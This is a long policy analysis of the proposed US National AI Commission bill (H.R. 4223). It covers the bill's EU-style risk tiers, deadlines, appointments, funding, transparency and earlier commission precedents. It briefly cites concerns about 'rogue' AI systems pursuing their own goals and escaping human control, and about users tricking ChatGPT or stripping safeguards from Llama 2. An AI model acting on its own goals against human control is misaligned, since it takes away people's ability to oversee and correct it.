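The commission's duties left the form of regulation open, but its final report had to propose a binding framework, so a member who concluded that existing law was enough would have had trouble fitting that conclusion into the report. This requirement is slightly at odds with Buck's argument for the bill, that Congress should hear from experts before the government acted.

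### The risk tiers and their European model

A risk-based approach sorts uses of AI into tiers and sets stricter rules for the higher ones. The bill named "unacceptable risks, high or limited risks, and minimal risks". The European Union was already working on the AI Act, a law with the same four labels, and Mintz's lawyers thought the bill directly mirrored the Act.

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official summary, explains what the labels mean in the European law:

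- Unacceptable: The law bans these uses. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with limited exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- High: Companies must meet strict requirements before they can sell these systems, including testing and human supervision. Examples are AI for recruitment, medical diagnosis and autonomous driving.
- Limited: Users must be told what they are dealing with, for instance that they are talking to a chatbot or that AI generated a picture.
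- Minimal: The law adds no rules for uses such as spam filters and video games.

Lieu's examples from January fit this scheme well. The self-driving car is high-risk, and the smart toaster would presumably be minimal-risk. Police facial recognition falls into two tiers. Live use in public is mostly illegal, while the European Commission, the EU's executive body, treats a system that identifies a shoplifter after the event as high-risk.

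H.R. 4223 used the European risk labels but left out the rules attached to them. It did not say that an unacceptable use should be illegal or what a company with a high-risk product would have to do, and it assigned no uses to any tier. Its phrase "high or limited risks" also combined two tiers that the European rules treat very differently. A company that makes hiring software, which is high-risk, has to document its system, check the quality of its data and keep activity logs. A company that makes a simple chatbot, which is limited-risk, mainly has to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot. The commission would have had to make nearly all the decisions that matter to companies.

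Like the comparison with drug approval, tiers based on use work poorly for general-purpose models, which have no single use. The EU added separate rules for these models and requires developers of any that may pose "systemic risks" to assess and reduce those risks. The bill also treated applications and general-purpose systems separately. The commission had to develop a binding approach for applications, but for powerful general-purpose systems it only had to consider whether an oversight structure was feasible.

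### The calendar

The commission would have written three reports for Congress and the president. An interim report would have given its findings and proposed any urgent regulatory or enforcement action. The final report would have set out the full framework, and a follow-up would have adjusted the recommendations and covered later developments. Most commissions must submit only one report to Congress, but the follow-up was a sensible addition because the technology was changing so quickly.

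The table shows the latest dates that the bill would have allowed if it had become law on 1 January 2024.

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment of members | 45 days after enactment | 15 February 2024 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 1 March 2024 |
| Interim report | 6 months after the appointment of all members | 15 August 2024 |
| Final report | 6 months after the interim report | 15 February 2025 |
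| Follow-up report | 1 year after the final report | 15 February 2026 |
| End of the commission | 30 days after the follow-up report | 17 March 2026 |

Mintz's analysis describes all three reports as coming at six-month intervals, but its own list correctly gives a year for the third.

On this calendar, the Congress that created the commission would have received only the interim report, in the middle of an election campaign. The final report would have gone to a new Congress and a new president who had not asked for it. The Congress would have been six weeks old, and Donald Trump would have been back in office for less than a month. Even if the bill had passed on the day Lieu introduced it, the final report would not have been due until August 2024.

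The change of president would also have exposed a flaw in the appointment rules. Members were to serve for the life of the commission, so Joe Biden's appointees would have stayed. But the bill required vacancies to be filled in the same way as the original appointments. If one of Biden's four free choices had resigned in 2025, Trump would apparently have named the replacement. Republicans could then have appointed eleven members and Democrats nine, contrary to the rule that each party appoint ten, and the bill had no provision for resolving the conflict.

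The deadlines for all three reports were counted from the day every member was in place, so a single late appointment would have pushed them all back. If the last member had been appointed three months late, in mid-May 2024, the final report would not have been due until mid-May 2025. Any of the five people making appointments could have caused such a delay. So could an opposing leader who was slow to send the president a list of names, since the bill set no separate deadline for the lists. The bill also had no penalty for lateness and gave nobody the power to make an appointment on someone else's behalf.

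Writing deadlines like this makes sense because, with a fixed calendar date, any delay in appointments would have cut into the commission's working time. Even so, six months for the interim report was tight. According to Straus, appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices may take six months or more from enactment, and the bill allowed seven and a half months for all of that plus the report.

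The commission would also have had limited opportunity to learn from the EU's AI law, because it would have closed before anyone could see how the most demanding requirements worked in practice. Lieu said that the United States would have "time to assess" the law and might copy it if it worked well. But negotiators did not reach a provisional agreement on it until December 2023, and it took effect in stages. The first bans applied from 2 February 2025, thirteen days before the commission's final report would have been due. The rules for general-purpose models followed that August. The EU has since postponed the most demanding rules, those for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys.

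### Information, staff and money

The commission could have hired a staff director and other employees, and borrowed staff from federal agencies. Every federal body would have had to give it information on request, "in accordance with applicable law". If the commission could not get the documents or testimony it needed, it would have had to notify the relevant committees of Congress and "appropriate investigative authorities".

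The commission would have had no power to subpoena testimony or documents, which is normal. Straus and Wolanin (2022), in *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions*, found that only twelve commissions created since 1989 had this power. Legislators may hesitate to give it to unelected private citizens. The clause about notifying Congress is much rarer, and it repeats the wording of the 2008 law on wartime contracting. Straus and Wolanin describe such a clause as one way to pressure uncooperative agencies.

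Lieu's commission would have needed subpoena power more than most commissions, because private companies held much of the information it had to understand. Only federal bodies would have been required to provide information. Hadfield had complained that developers no longer disclosed the size or training data of their largest models. If the commission had asked for those details, a company could have refused. A congressional committee could then have issued a subpoena, but only if its leaders wanted to.

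Companies might have cooperated anyway. The commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis had subpoena power and reported that most firms voluntarily gave it what it wanted. But one study that Straus and Wolanin cite found that the commission was slow to use its subpoenas, which let some firms stall until its time ran out. The AI commission would have had six months between reports, so a company would not have had to stall for long.

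More unusually, H.R. 4223 also omitted explicit authority to hold hearings and to sign contracts, which nearly all commissions receive. The omission on hearings probably mattered little, since the bill assumed that the commission would take testimony, and willing witnesses don't need a formal summons. The omission on contracts could have mattered more, because the commission would have needed a way to pay an outside laboratory if it wanted one to test a model.

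The bill did not provide money for the commission or identify where it would come from. By contrast, the 2018 law that created an earlier AI commission set aside up to $10 million from the defense budget. In a 2019 review of 134 commissions that studied policy or investigated events, the Congressional Research Service found that the laws creating 33 of them, about a quarter, did not provide or identify funding either. Commissions with available records spent between several hundred thousand dollars and more than $13 million.

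Congress could have funded the commission later through a spending bill. It would have needed one even if H.R. 4223 had authorized a sum, because an authorization does not itself supply money. Until it was funded, the commission would have depended largely on borrowed staff. It could not have accepted donations, since commissions generally need explicit permission to do so. The bill also did not cover members' travel, which almost all commissions reimburse, although most commissioners serve without pay.

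### Tied votes and closed meetings

The bill had no rule for breaking a tie. It also did not set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present, although most commission laws do. As is common, it did not specify the vote needed to approve a report. Commissions in that situation generally decide by simple majority, so with all twenty members voting, a recommendation would have needed eleven votes, including at least one from each party's appointees.

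Straus warns that an even split can leave a commission on a divisive subject unable to act. This would have been a real risk for the National AI Commission, which would have had to decide whether to recommend a new federal regulator. It might have produced a vague report that everyone could sign, or missed its deadline while the two sides argued. The bill did not provide for dissenting opinions, which some commission laws expressly allow.

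A tie-breaking vote would have been a poor remedy, though, because it would have given one party control of the report. A one-party report would have been little use to a sponsor who needed votes from both parties. If ten Republican and ten Democratic appointees could not agree on an agency after a year of study, Congress was unlikely to create one. Leaving out a tie-breaking vote is easier to defend than leaving out money or access to company records.

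Lieu also promised more openness than the bill required. In his office's announcement, he said the commission would give policymakers and the public "the basis and reasoning for the recommendations and what information was relied upon". At Georgetown he contrasted it with private meetings between members of Congress and AI experts. The bill did not require public hearings, open meetings or the publication of any evidence. It required the commission to send reports with findings and recommendations to Congress and the president, but did not mention the public.

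The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires many advisory bodies to open their meetings and records, would probably not have applied to the commission. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that the act generally covers bodies that the president or an agency sets up or controls. When a law does not specify whether the act applies, the sponsoring agency or a court may have to decide. There was a good argument that the commission would have been exempt, because it would have been in the legislative branch and congressional leaders would have chosen most of its members.

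The final report would probably have become public anyway, since Lieu wanted people to see it and nothing in the bill made it confidential, but the evidence behind it might not have. A company could have briefed the commission privately, and readers would have had no right to learn what the company said or how much weight the members gave it. Congress has used a sentence or two in earlier laws to make commissions more open. A 2003 law required a commission on prison rape to hold public hearings, and a 1994 law required one on the intelligence agencies to publish an unclassified version of its report wherever feasible.

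## How much of the concern about catastrophe reached the bill?

Very little of the concern about catastrophe reached the text of H.R. 4223. The bill never uses the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction", although Lieu had signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI three weeks before he introduced it. The sponsors addressed their worst fears in narrower bills on nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They gave the commission a mandate general enough that both technology lobbyists and people worried about human survival could support the bill.

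### What the sponsors feared, and when

ChatGPT wrote the opening paragraph of Lieu's January article, about autonomous weapons. In the rest of the article, Lieu described no way for AI to escape human control or kill people in large numbers, though he closed by warning of "a more dystopian future".

Eshoo had raised a catastrophic risk before he did. In October 2022, six weeks before the release of ChatGPT, she wrote to the national security adviser and the White House science office about the danger AI posed to biosecurity, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP on AI* (2022). The following July, she and Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill under which a federal health agency would monitor and report on the risk of people using AI to develop new pathogens. Two senators, one from each party, introduced the same bill, according to Akin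 Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023).

Lieu's public position changed in the spring of 2023. In April he introduced a bill on AI and nuclear launch. He then signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported its publication on 30 May. Other signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

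The one-sentence statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction or what governments should do about it. At the Brookings event in September, Anton Korinek, who had also signed it, asked Lieu how he explained the risks to constituents. Lieu replied that the statement had identified two risks, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and described how AI could make each worse. But the statement names those two as dangers of similar importance to AI, not as ways AI would kill everyone.

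Dan Hendrycks, who organized the statement, gave a longer list of risks at the same event: malicious use, accidents, competition that pushes developers to cut corners, and "rogue" AI systems that pursue goals of their own. He too put malicious use and competition first for the next few years. Lieu's 2023 remarks were almost entirely about what people might do with AI or allow it to do. "It's a tool," he told the Rotary Club of Beverly Hills in August, adding that it was neither a person nor sentient. His most colorful remark, to TIME, was that AI would become "a supersonic jet engine in a few years, with a personality", which does not clearly describe a loss of human control.

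### Three groups of dangerous AI

Lieu gave the Rotary Club a scheme for sorting AI that he kept using for years, according to the Beverly Hills Courier's *Rep. Lieu Sounds AI Warning Bell in BH Rotary Speech* (2023). At Brookings a month later, he added an image to it, describing most AI as a large ocean that lawmakers could ignore, with a toaster that has a preference for bagels as an example. He said lawmakers might care about the AI in a "small lake", and he sorted that AI into three "buckets".

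| Lieu's group | His examples | What he proposed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can destroy the world | Nuclear launch without a human decision; help for terrorists making viruses | His nuclear-launch bill; a bill on viruses, still in preparation |
| AI that can kill individuals | Cars, trains and planes | More regulators who understand AI |
| AI that harms society | Bias in hiring, credit decisions and facial recognition | His facial recognition bill; he called this group the hardest |

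Lieu wanted Congress to pass specific laws against the first group, the most extreme dangers, while the commission's experts worked out the rest. "Nothing precludes us from passing regulation in the meantime," he told Selvin. Selvin's profile describes the nuclear bill as a particularly urgent priority.

This division of labor made sense given his other argument for a commission, that time would help. At Brookings he said that experts might predict 67 harms and none might happen, or three might, along with "one really huge harm we haven't even thought of". Waiting to see which harms occur is a bad way to handle anything that could destroy the world, though it is reasonable for biased hiring software, since a later law can stop the practice and courts can compensate the victims.

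Of Lieu's examples, the engineered virus pointed most clearly toward regulating AI companies. By his account, MIT professor Kevin Esvelt asked students to try to design a harmful virus using generative AI, and they found a way in about an hour. Lieu called this "quite frightening". He was summarizing a classroom exercise secondhand, and finding a design for a virus is much easier than making one in a laboratory. But he used the example to raise the question of whether government agencies should be able to tell AI companies to stop something or to build better safeguards.

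Lieu had a related worry about models that anyone can download. OpenAI could respond when someone tricked ChatGPT into giving dangerous answers, but users could remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 much more easily. He had asked Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department works on nuclear proliferation, whether the government should allow very large models without safeguards. He said he was still undecided.

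Lieu talked about catastrophe far less when he was promoting the commission. On the day the bill was introduced, he told the Washington Post that AI could be disruptive and "could also potentially harm us", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan lawmakers aim to create AI commission with new bill*. In an interview for FedScoop's *Reps. Buck and Lieu* soon afterwards, he listed discrimination, cyberattacks, disinformation and lost jobs. He did ask for more federal grants for research on AI safety and risks. He had signed the extinction statement only weeks earlier, so either extinction was not his main concern or he did not think that raising it would help sell the bill.

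### The nuclear-launch bill

Lieu and Buck had already agreed to legislate against a catastrophic risk. On 26 April 2023 they and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced H.R. 2894, a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the companion bill.

The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023), would have banned federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control". It used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapons system, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. Meaningful human control meant that people controlled the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location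 and manner of use.

According to the findings at the front of the nuclear bill, a large nuclear war would kill millions of people and cause firestorms, radioactive fallout, failed agriculture and "catastrophic climate results". The bill's sponsors therefore had no general objection to alarming language in legislation.

The bill would have changed little at first, because the government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2023) presented the bill as protection against "any future change in policy". This protection would have been useful because an administration can revise its own policy without asking Congress. But the ban would still have allowed a president to choose targets and order a launch after an AI system wrongly reported an incoming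 attack, since a human would have been in control in the bill's sense.

In July, Lieu tried to add the rule to the annual defense policy bill. Fox News reported that two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani and Zachary Nunn, and four other Democrats supported his amendment, one of more than 1,300 that members had proposed. The version that Fox described still defined human control. The revised text of 10 July, U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023), is a single sentence ordering the defense secretary to require meaningful human control for any nuclear launch. It doesn't define the term, which would have given the Pentagon much more freedom to decide what it meant.

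Congress later enacted a related principle in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in the AI law database AGORA, summarizes it as a policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards and that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons must still require "positive human actions". The section's heading labels it a "sense of Congress", which usually means a statement of opinion and is weaker than a ban on spending. In July 2026, Beyer joined a bipartisan proposal to write human oversight of AI weapons into law, with an exemption for missile defense, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

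### What the commission's text contained

Three passages in H.R. 4223 come closest to addressing catastrophic risk. The clearest would have required the commission to consider whether an oversight structure for "powerful" general-purpose systems was feasible. That description would cover a model that could help someone make a virus. But the bill did not specify which dangers the commission should look for, and the commission could have satisfied the clause by reporting that no such structure was feasible.

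The phrase "unacceptable risks" was weaker than it sounds. It came from the European scheme, whose top tier covers practices that threaten people's rights more than their survival. The phrase also applied to particular applications of AI, while the most worrying models are general-purpose.

The bill also called for guardrails to keep AI "aligned with values shared by all Americans". Researchers who worry about losing control of AI use "alignment" to mean getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, but readers of the bill interpreted the word differently. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who endorsed the bill, wrote about alignment with "democratic values". Mintz explained the clause by citing Buck's remark that the country would use its AI to "counter the evil that will come from other places" and from within the United States.

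The omission of catastrophe from H.R. 4223 is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. The bill had no findings section, where sponsors usually describe the problem they want to solve, and it did not mention discrimination, privacy, disinformation, road accidents or any other harm either.

### From one agency to any structure

The wording on an agency softened more visibly. In January, Lieu wanted a commission to recommend "how to structure a federal agency to regulate A.I.", so only the agency's design was undecided. By June the bill referred to "any governmental structures that may be needed", which allowed for the possibility of no new body. By September, Lieu was "agnostic" between one agency and several, though he still argued for delegating the work.

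Buck is a likely reason for the change. "I'm not in favor of one agency with one commission," he told FedScoop, because an outside group could capture it too easily. He wanted to spread oversight across the government. Google, which Buck had often criticized, also opposed a single AI regulator, while Microsoft and OpenAI supported one. Lieu gave a different explanation at Georgetown in June, saying that the government could enforce an AI law in several ways and that experts should recommend one. Both explanations may be true, but Buck would have been unlikely to sponsor a bill that required an agency.

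### Why Buck joined

Buck's reasons had little to do with extinction. He cited national security in the sponsors' announcement. He said at Georgetown that private companies would work out how to innovate, and that lawmakers only had to make sure the results did not "infringe on our rights". He also wanted the United States to stay ahead of other countries.

His distrust of large technology companies also shaped his view of the market. He told FedScoop that he wanted "five or six major generative AI competitors" and not another Google. He hoped the commission would include experts from two conservative groups, the Bull Moose Project and American Compass. He thought the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles, had useful parts but also "some woke items". Lieu strongly supported the blueprint because it addressed discrimination. The two sponsors would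 probably have disagreed about much of what the commission recommended.

Buck also thought that Congress had neglected the internet after passing its first laws on it. He told Fox News in June 2023 that Congress was already behind on AI, and that it should pass the bill quickly but take its time choosing the commission's members. He wanted the commission to last long enough to see some results of new laws and regulations. But under the bill, it would have closed about a year after its final report, probably before Congress had passed a law based on that report.

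### What the mild wording bought

Ted Lieu's office published ten endorsements with the bill, including one from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The institute wrote that the risks of increasingly powerful AI, if not urgently addressed, were "comparable in magnitude to those posed by nuclear weapons and pandemics". It called a "centralized authority" over advanced AI a critical step. The bill would not have created such an authority, and Buck opposed creating one.

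The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group for technology companies, praised the same bill for the opposite reason. Its president, Jason Oxman, was pleased that policymakers were "fully understanding AI technology before considering how it might be regulated". He expected the bill to bring the industry "to the table". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, did not formally endorse the bill but thanked Congress for "gathering information before writing regulations" that could affect American leadership (CCIA, 2023).

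Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cared most about democracy, consumers, financial markets and workers. It welcomed the prospect of recommendations on "a potential new agency". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, also mentioned a possible agency but put more weight on the commission's independence. He feared both no regulation and regulation that favored established companies. Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who supported the bill, told Selvin that it came "so late in the game" and that the members might be too beholden to industry.

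These supporters agreed that Congress should ask the question but expected different answers. That is a normal way to build a coalition, and it isn't necessarily a weakness in a study. A commission required to recommend an agency would have lost Buck's support, and probably ITI's, before it met. If the members of a commission without that requirement had reached agreement, their report might have persuaded people whom Lieu could not.

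The less charitable view is that the sponsors weakened the concern until it no longer required anyone to act. An organization that put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons endorsed a bill that required nobody to do anything about AI for at least a year. A skeptical company or legislator could support the bill while committing to almost nothing, so their support was a poor guide to whether they would back an actual rule.

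The first view is more convincing about the agency, and the second about catastrophe. Buck explicitly opposed a single regulator, but he did not object to legislating against a disaster. The nuclear bill had five Republican cosponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), as many as the commission bill had, counting Buck. Without mentioning an agency, H.R. 4223 could have required the commission to study how general-purpose models might help cause mass deaths.

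The comparison is not quite fair, because the nuclear bill restricted only the Pentagon, which said it already followed the rule. A clause about dangerous models would have targeted the companies that ITI and CCIA represent. Even so, a duty to study the danger would have been a modest demand on them. Its absence mattered most for engineered viruses, where Lieu himself had raised the possibility of giving agencies power over AI companies. Eshoo's biosecurity bill would only have produced another report. The commission could have proposed urgent action against such a danger in its interim report, but only if its members had decided on their own that the danger was urgent.

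Lieu later stopped arguing for patience. In September 2023, he said at a Washington Post event that it could be "too early" to regulate AI, MeriTalk reported. In a November 2025 talk, he sorted the dangers into the same three groups but called it "insane" not to regulate AI as soon as possible, according to *Congress MUST Regulate AI NOW!* (2025), from his office. By August 2026, he was calling for a "kill switch", the idea behind his shutdown bill that year.

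## Why begin with a study commission, and has that worked before?

Ted Lieu wanted a commission first because he thought Congress would reject an agency if he asked for one directly. Earlier commissions had led to important laws, including the ones that created a director of national intelligence in 2004 and a national cyber director in 2021. But those laws reorganized the government, while Lieu's commission had to propose binding rules on AI that would fall largely on private companies. It also lacked most of the conditions under which commissions tend to succeed.

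### The reasons for studying first

In his January article, Lieu wrote that going from almost no regulation to an entire agency "would not pass Congress", so the work had to proceed in steps. That argument would hold even if every member understood AI. But nine days later, at an event covered in MeriTalk's *Rep. Ted Lieu Looks to Introduce Legislation to Create Bipartisan AI Committee*, he suggested that the votes were missing because many members didn't understand what AI could do.

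A private dinner with Sam Altman in May strengthened that impression. Lieu was one of dozens of lawmakers there, and he told The Washington Post (*Lawmakers propose 'blue-ribbon' AI commission*, 2023) that a number of them had clearly never seen generative AI before. He wanted some time to pass "before we put something massive into law". He thought his colleagues needed to know what the systems produce and what they might do, but he did not expect them to learn how the algorithms work, since Congress deals with hundreds of subjects in which its members are not experts. But hearings and briefings could teach them what they needed without a new law, and Congress was already holding plenty of both.

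Lieu also doubted that Congress could define AI, though it had already done so in the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The act describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition covers Lieu's smart toaster as well as the most powerful chatbot, so it does little to solve his real problem of deciding which systems to regulate. A narrow law can avoid that problem, as his nuclear-launch bill did by borrowing the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

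At the Brookings event in September, Lieu said that time would show which of the predicted harms actually occurred. He also wanted the evidence to be public. He said it did not help the American people if he talked to 37 AI experts or to "Silicon Valley titans", because nobody else would know what they had told him. Sarah T. Roberts, the UCLA professor who supported the bill, similarly complained to Selvin about closed-door meetings with invited guests. This is a good reason for a public inquiry, although the bill let the commissioners decide how public their inquiry would be.

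Buck cared more about regular review after the first law, which he thought Congress had neglected with the internet. In Fox News' *GOP Rep. Ken Buck discusses push for new AI commission*, he worried that members would pass something on AI, say "We did it" and walk away. He also defended Congress's slow pace, saying nobody should want a law affecting the whole country to pass overnight. But the bill provided for only one follow-up report, so a permanent advisory body would have suited his purpose better.

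Lieu's case for an agency weakens his reasons for waiting. He had argued that an agency could reverse its own mistakes. If so, Congress had less need to know exactly what to regulate before creating one. The commission is easier to justify as a way to settle what an agency can't change by itself, such as its legal powers, leadership and division of labor with existing regulators.

### What a year of study could cost

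A year of study is a long delay if AI is becoming dangerous quickly. Dan Hendrycks warned at Brookings that the time available "could be fairly short" if progress continued at the same pace. Even if the bill had become law at the start of 2024, the final report might not have arrived until February 2025, two years after Lieu's article. Congress would then have needed to pass another law, and a new agency would have needed to hire staff and write rules.

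Waiting to see which harms occur does not work for irreversible harms, because the first clear evidence may be the disaster itself. The absence of a disaster is also weak evidence of safety. If an AI catastrophe had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, three years would pass without one about 94 percent of the time. After those three years, lawmakers would have almost no more reason to feel safe than they had at the start.

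Some supporters of the bill wanted Congress to study and legislate at the same time. Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, said in the announcement from Ted Lieu's office that Congress "must act urgently" on AI, and that the commission could meanwhile begin working out a strategy for the next decade. Gillian Hadfield, who was not discussing the bill, thought the government could start her proposed register of the largest models quite quickly.

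H.R. 4223 contained two partial answers to the objection. One was the clause stating that the bill was not meant to stop Congress from legislating before the commission reported. Congress has acted ahead of a commission before. It created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 and passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, in July 2010, six months before the commission published its report. But Congress was under enormous pressure to act then because the banks had just nearly collapsed, whereas the AI bill gave it no new reason to act.

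Lieu weakened this answer himself. He told The Washington Post that it would be "prudent" to hold off on "overarching legislation" until the commission had reported, and that Congress could legislate in "discrete areas" such as national security in the meantime. That exception would cover a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons but not a regulator with power over the developers of general-purpose models, so he was advising Congress to wait on the question where delay might be most dangerous.

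The bill text published by the U.S. House required the commission's interim report to include any urgent proposals. Congress has acted on early proposals before, adopting some of the interim recommendations of an earlier commission on AI and national security two months before that commission issued its final report. Still, Congress would have had to act on the proposals quickly, and the new commission might not have agreed on what was urgent in its first six months.

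Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, didn't want to wait for a report. On 5 June 2023, two weeks before Lieu introduced his bill, he proposed requiring all generative AI to carry the words "this output has been generated by artificial intelligence". The Federal Trade Commission would have enforced the rule, according to Fox News (2023), so the bill needed neither a new agency nor a study. According to Nextgov's *New bill proposes warning labels to AI-generated material* (2023), Torres acknowledged a danger in both under-regulating and over-regulating, and called disclosure "the simplest place to start".

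Torres spoke of AI as a potential weapon of mass destruction and of managing its "existential risks", but the label he proposed would do nothing to stop someone from using a model to design a virus. It also had an obvious weakness as a defense against disinformation, since the people most determined to deceive would remove it. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, told Fox News that the bill might not be "the best solution", although she agreed that people should know when they are looking at AI-generated content.

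Torres's bill did no better than Lieu's. It reached a subcommittee on 9 June and went no further, according to LegiScan's *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023). This weakens the objection that a commission would delay urgent action, which assumes that Congress would have acted sooner without one. If there was no majority even for requiring a label, a year of study would have delayed very little. But a commission could still have let members take credit for addressing a controversial subject without taking a position on it, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the standard criticisms of commissions.

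### Four precedents

At Brookings, Lieu defended his approach by citing an AI commission "on the military side" and said the government had adopted a number of its recommendations. He meant the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Two other commissions had produced clearer results, and a fourth was proposed but never met.

| Commission | Legal basis | From law to final report | What Congress enacted |
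|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission | Intelligence authorization act, November 2002 | 20 months | Intelligence reform act of December 2004, which created the director of national intelligence |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | Annual defense act, August 2018 | 19 months | 25 recommendations in January 2021, including the national cyber director |
| National Security Commission on AI | Annual defense act, August 2018 | 30 months | Parts of several defense acts, mostly on the military's own use of AI |
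| Encryption commission (McCaul and Warner) | None, because the 2016 bill did not pass | No report | Nothing |

The 9/11 Commission is the most famous success. Its five Democrats and five Republicans investigated the attacks of September 2001 and found that the intelligence agencies had failed to share information. In July 2004 they proposed a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism center. The Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011) recounts that President George W. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees initially opposed the changes, but public support overcame their opposition. The reform became law less than five months after the report.

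Congress first investigated the September 11 attacks through a joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees. The inquiry found important failures but split along party lines over who was to blame, according to Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. The 9/11 Commission did agree, partly because its members no longer held office. This strongly supports Lieu's belief that outsiders can settle what legislators cannot. But nearly 3,000 people had died and the victims' families campaigned for the reforms, while an AI commission had no comparable public pressure behind it.

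Lieu's bill provided no money for its commission, and even the 9/11 Commission ran short. Tim Roemer, who helped write the law that created the 9/11 Commission and then served on it, says in Just Security's *Lessons from the 9/11 Commission* that he capped its funding at an unreasonably low level. Members had to go back to Congress for more money and more time, which Roemer thought potentially threatened their independence.

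The Cyberspace Solarium Commission is closer to what Lieu had in mind. Congress asked it in 2018 for a strategy to defend the country against major cyberattacks, and no single disaster prompted the request. Four of its fourteen members were sitting legislators, including the co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. The commission published its report, along with draft legislation, in March 2020. Less than ten months later, the annual defense act included 25 of its recommendations and created a Senate-confirmed national cyber director in the White House.

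The national cyber director's office is the best precedent for a commission leading to a new office without a crisis. It is a weaker precedent for an AI regulator, because the director coordinates federal policy and advises the president but cannot write rules for companies. The commission also had a practical advantage because Congress passes a defense act every year, and the legislators on the commission could put their proposals into it. (President Trump vetoed that year's act for other reasons, and Congress overrode him.) Civilian AI policy has no such annual bill.

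The same 2018 law created the National Security Commission on AI, which had fifteen members. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google also served. Roberts feared that Lieu's commission would have this kind of membership. The commission on national security did not publish its final report, which ran to more than 700 pages, until March 2021.

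Lieu was right that Congress and the executive branch adopted some of the commission's work. The defense act of January 2021 followed its advice to have the Pentagon's AI office report to the department's top leadership, and a 2022 law on the government's use of AI required officials to consider its recommended practices. But by the time Lieu introduced his bill, Congress had not created the academy that the commission wanted for training government technologists, and it had provided far less than the $32 billion a year that the commission recommended for civilian AI research by 2026. The measures that passed mostly concerned how the government organizes and buys its own technology, so they are poor evidence that Congress would accept a commission's advice on regulating technology outside government.

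The earlier AI commission also complicates Lieu's argument about openness. It first met in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued it. A federal judge ruled in 2019 that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, and in 2020 that it had to open its meetings. Congress had placed that commission in the executive branch. The same lawsuit against Lieu's commission would very likely have failed, because it would have been in the legislative branch, where the Freedom of Information Act does not apply and the open meetings law probably wouldn't have either.

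All three of these commissions took longer than the thirteen and a half months that H.R. 4223 allowed from enactment to the final report. Meeting that deadline was possible, but a commission that had to design a regulatory system for AI would probably have asked for an extension.

Some proposed commissions are never created, including one on encryption. In February 2016 the FBI was trying to make Apple unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, arguing that the tool the FBI wanted would endanger every customer. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, and Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a commission to look for a solution.

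Their bill closely resembled Lieu's. Each party's leaders would have chosen eight of the sixteen members, from fields that included cryptography, law enforcement, the technology industry and civil liberties. The commission would have issued an interim report after six months and a final report after a year. Apple had publicly supported the idea of an expert commission. In late March, however, the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped its case, which removed the most pressing reason for Congress to act. Two House committees set up a working group of their own members, which reported that December, and the commission bill expired at the end of that Congress.

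McCaul was a committee chairman in the majority party and had a prominent Senate partner, while Lieu was in the minority. Even so, the parties' common interest in a study was not enough to pass the encryption bill in 2016, probably because it was a standalone bill, like H.R. 4223. The three successful commissions all became law as part of larger bills that Congress was going to pass anyway.

### When do commissions lead to reform?

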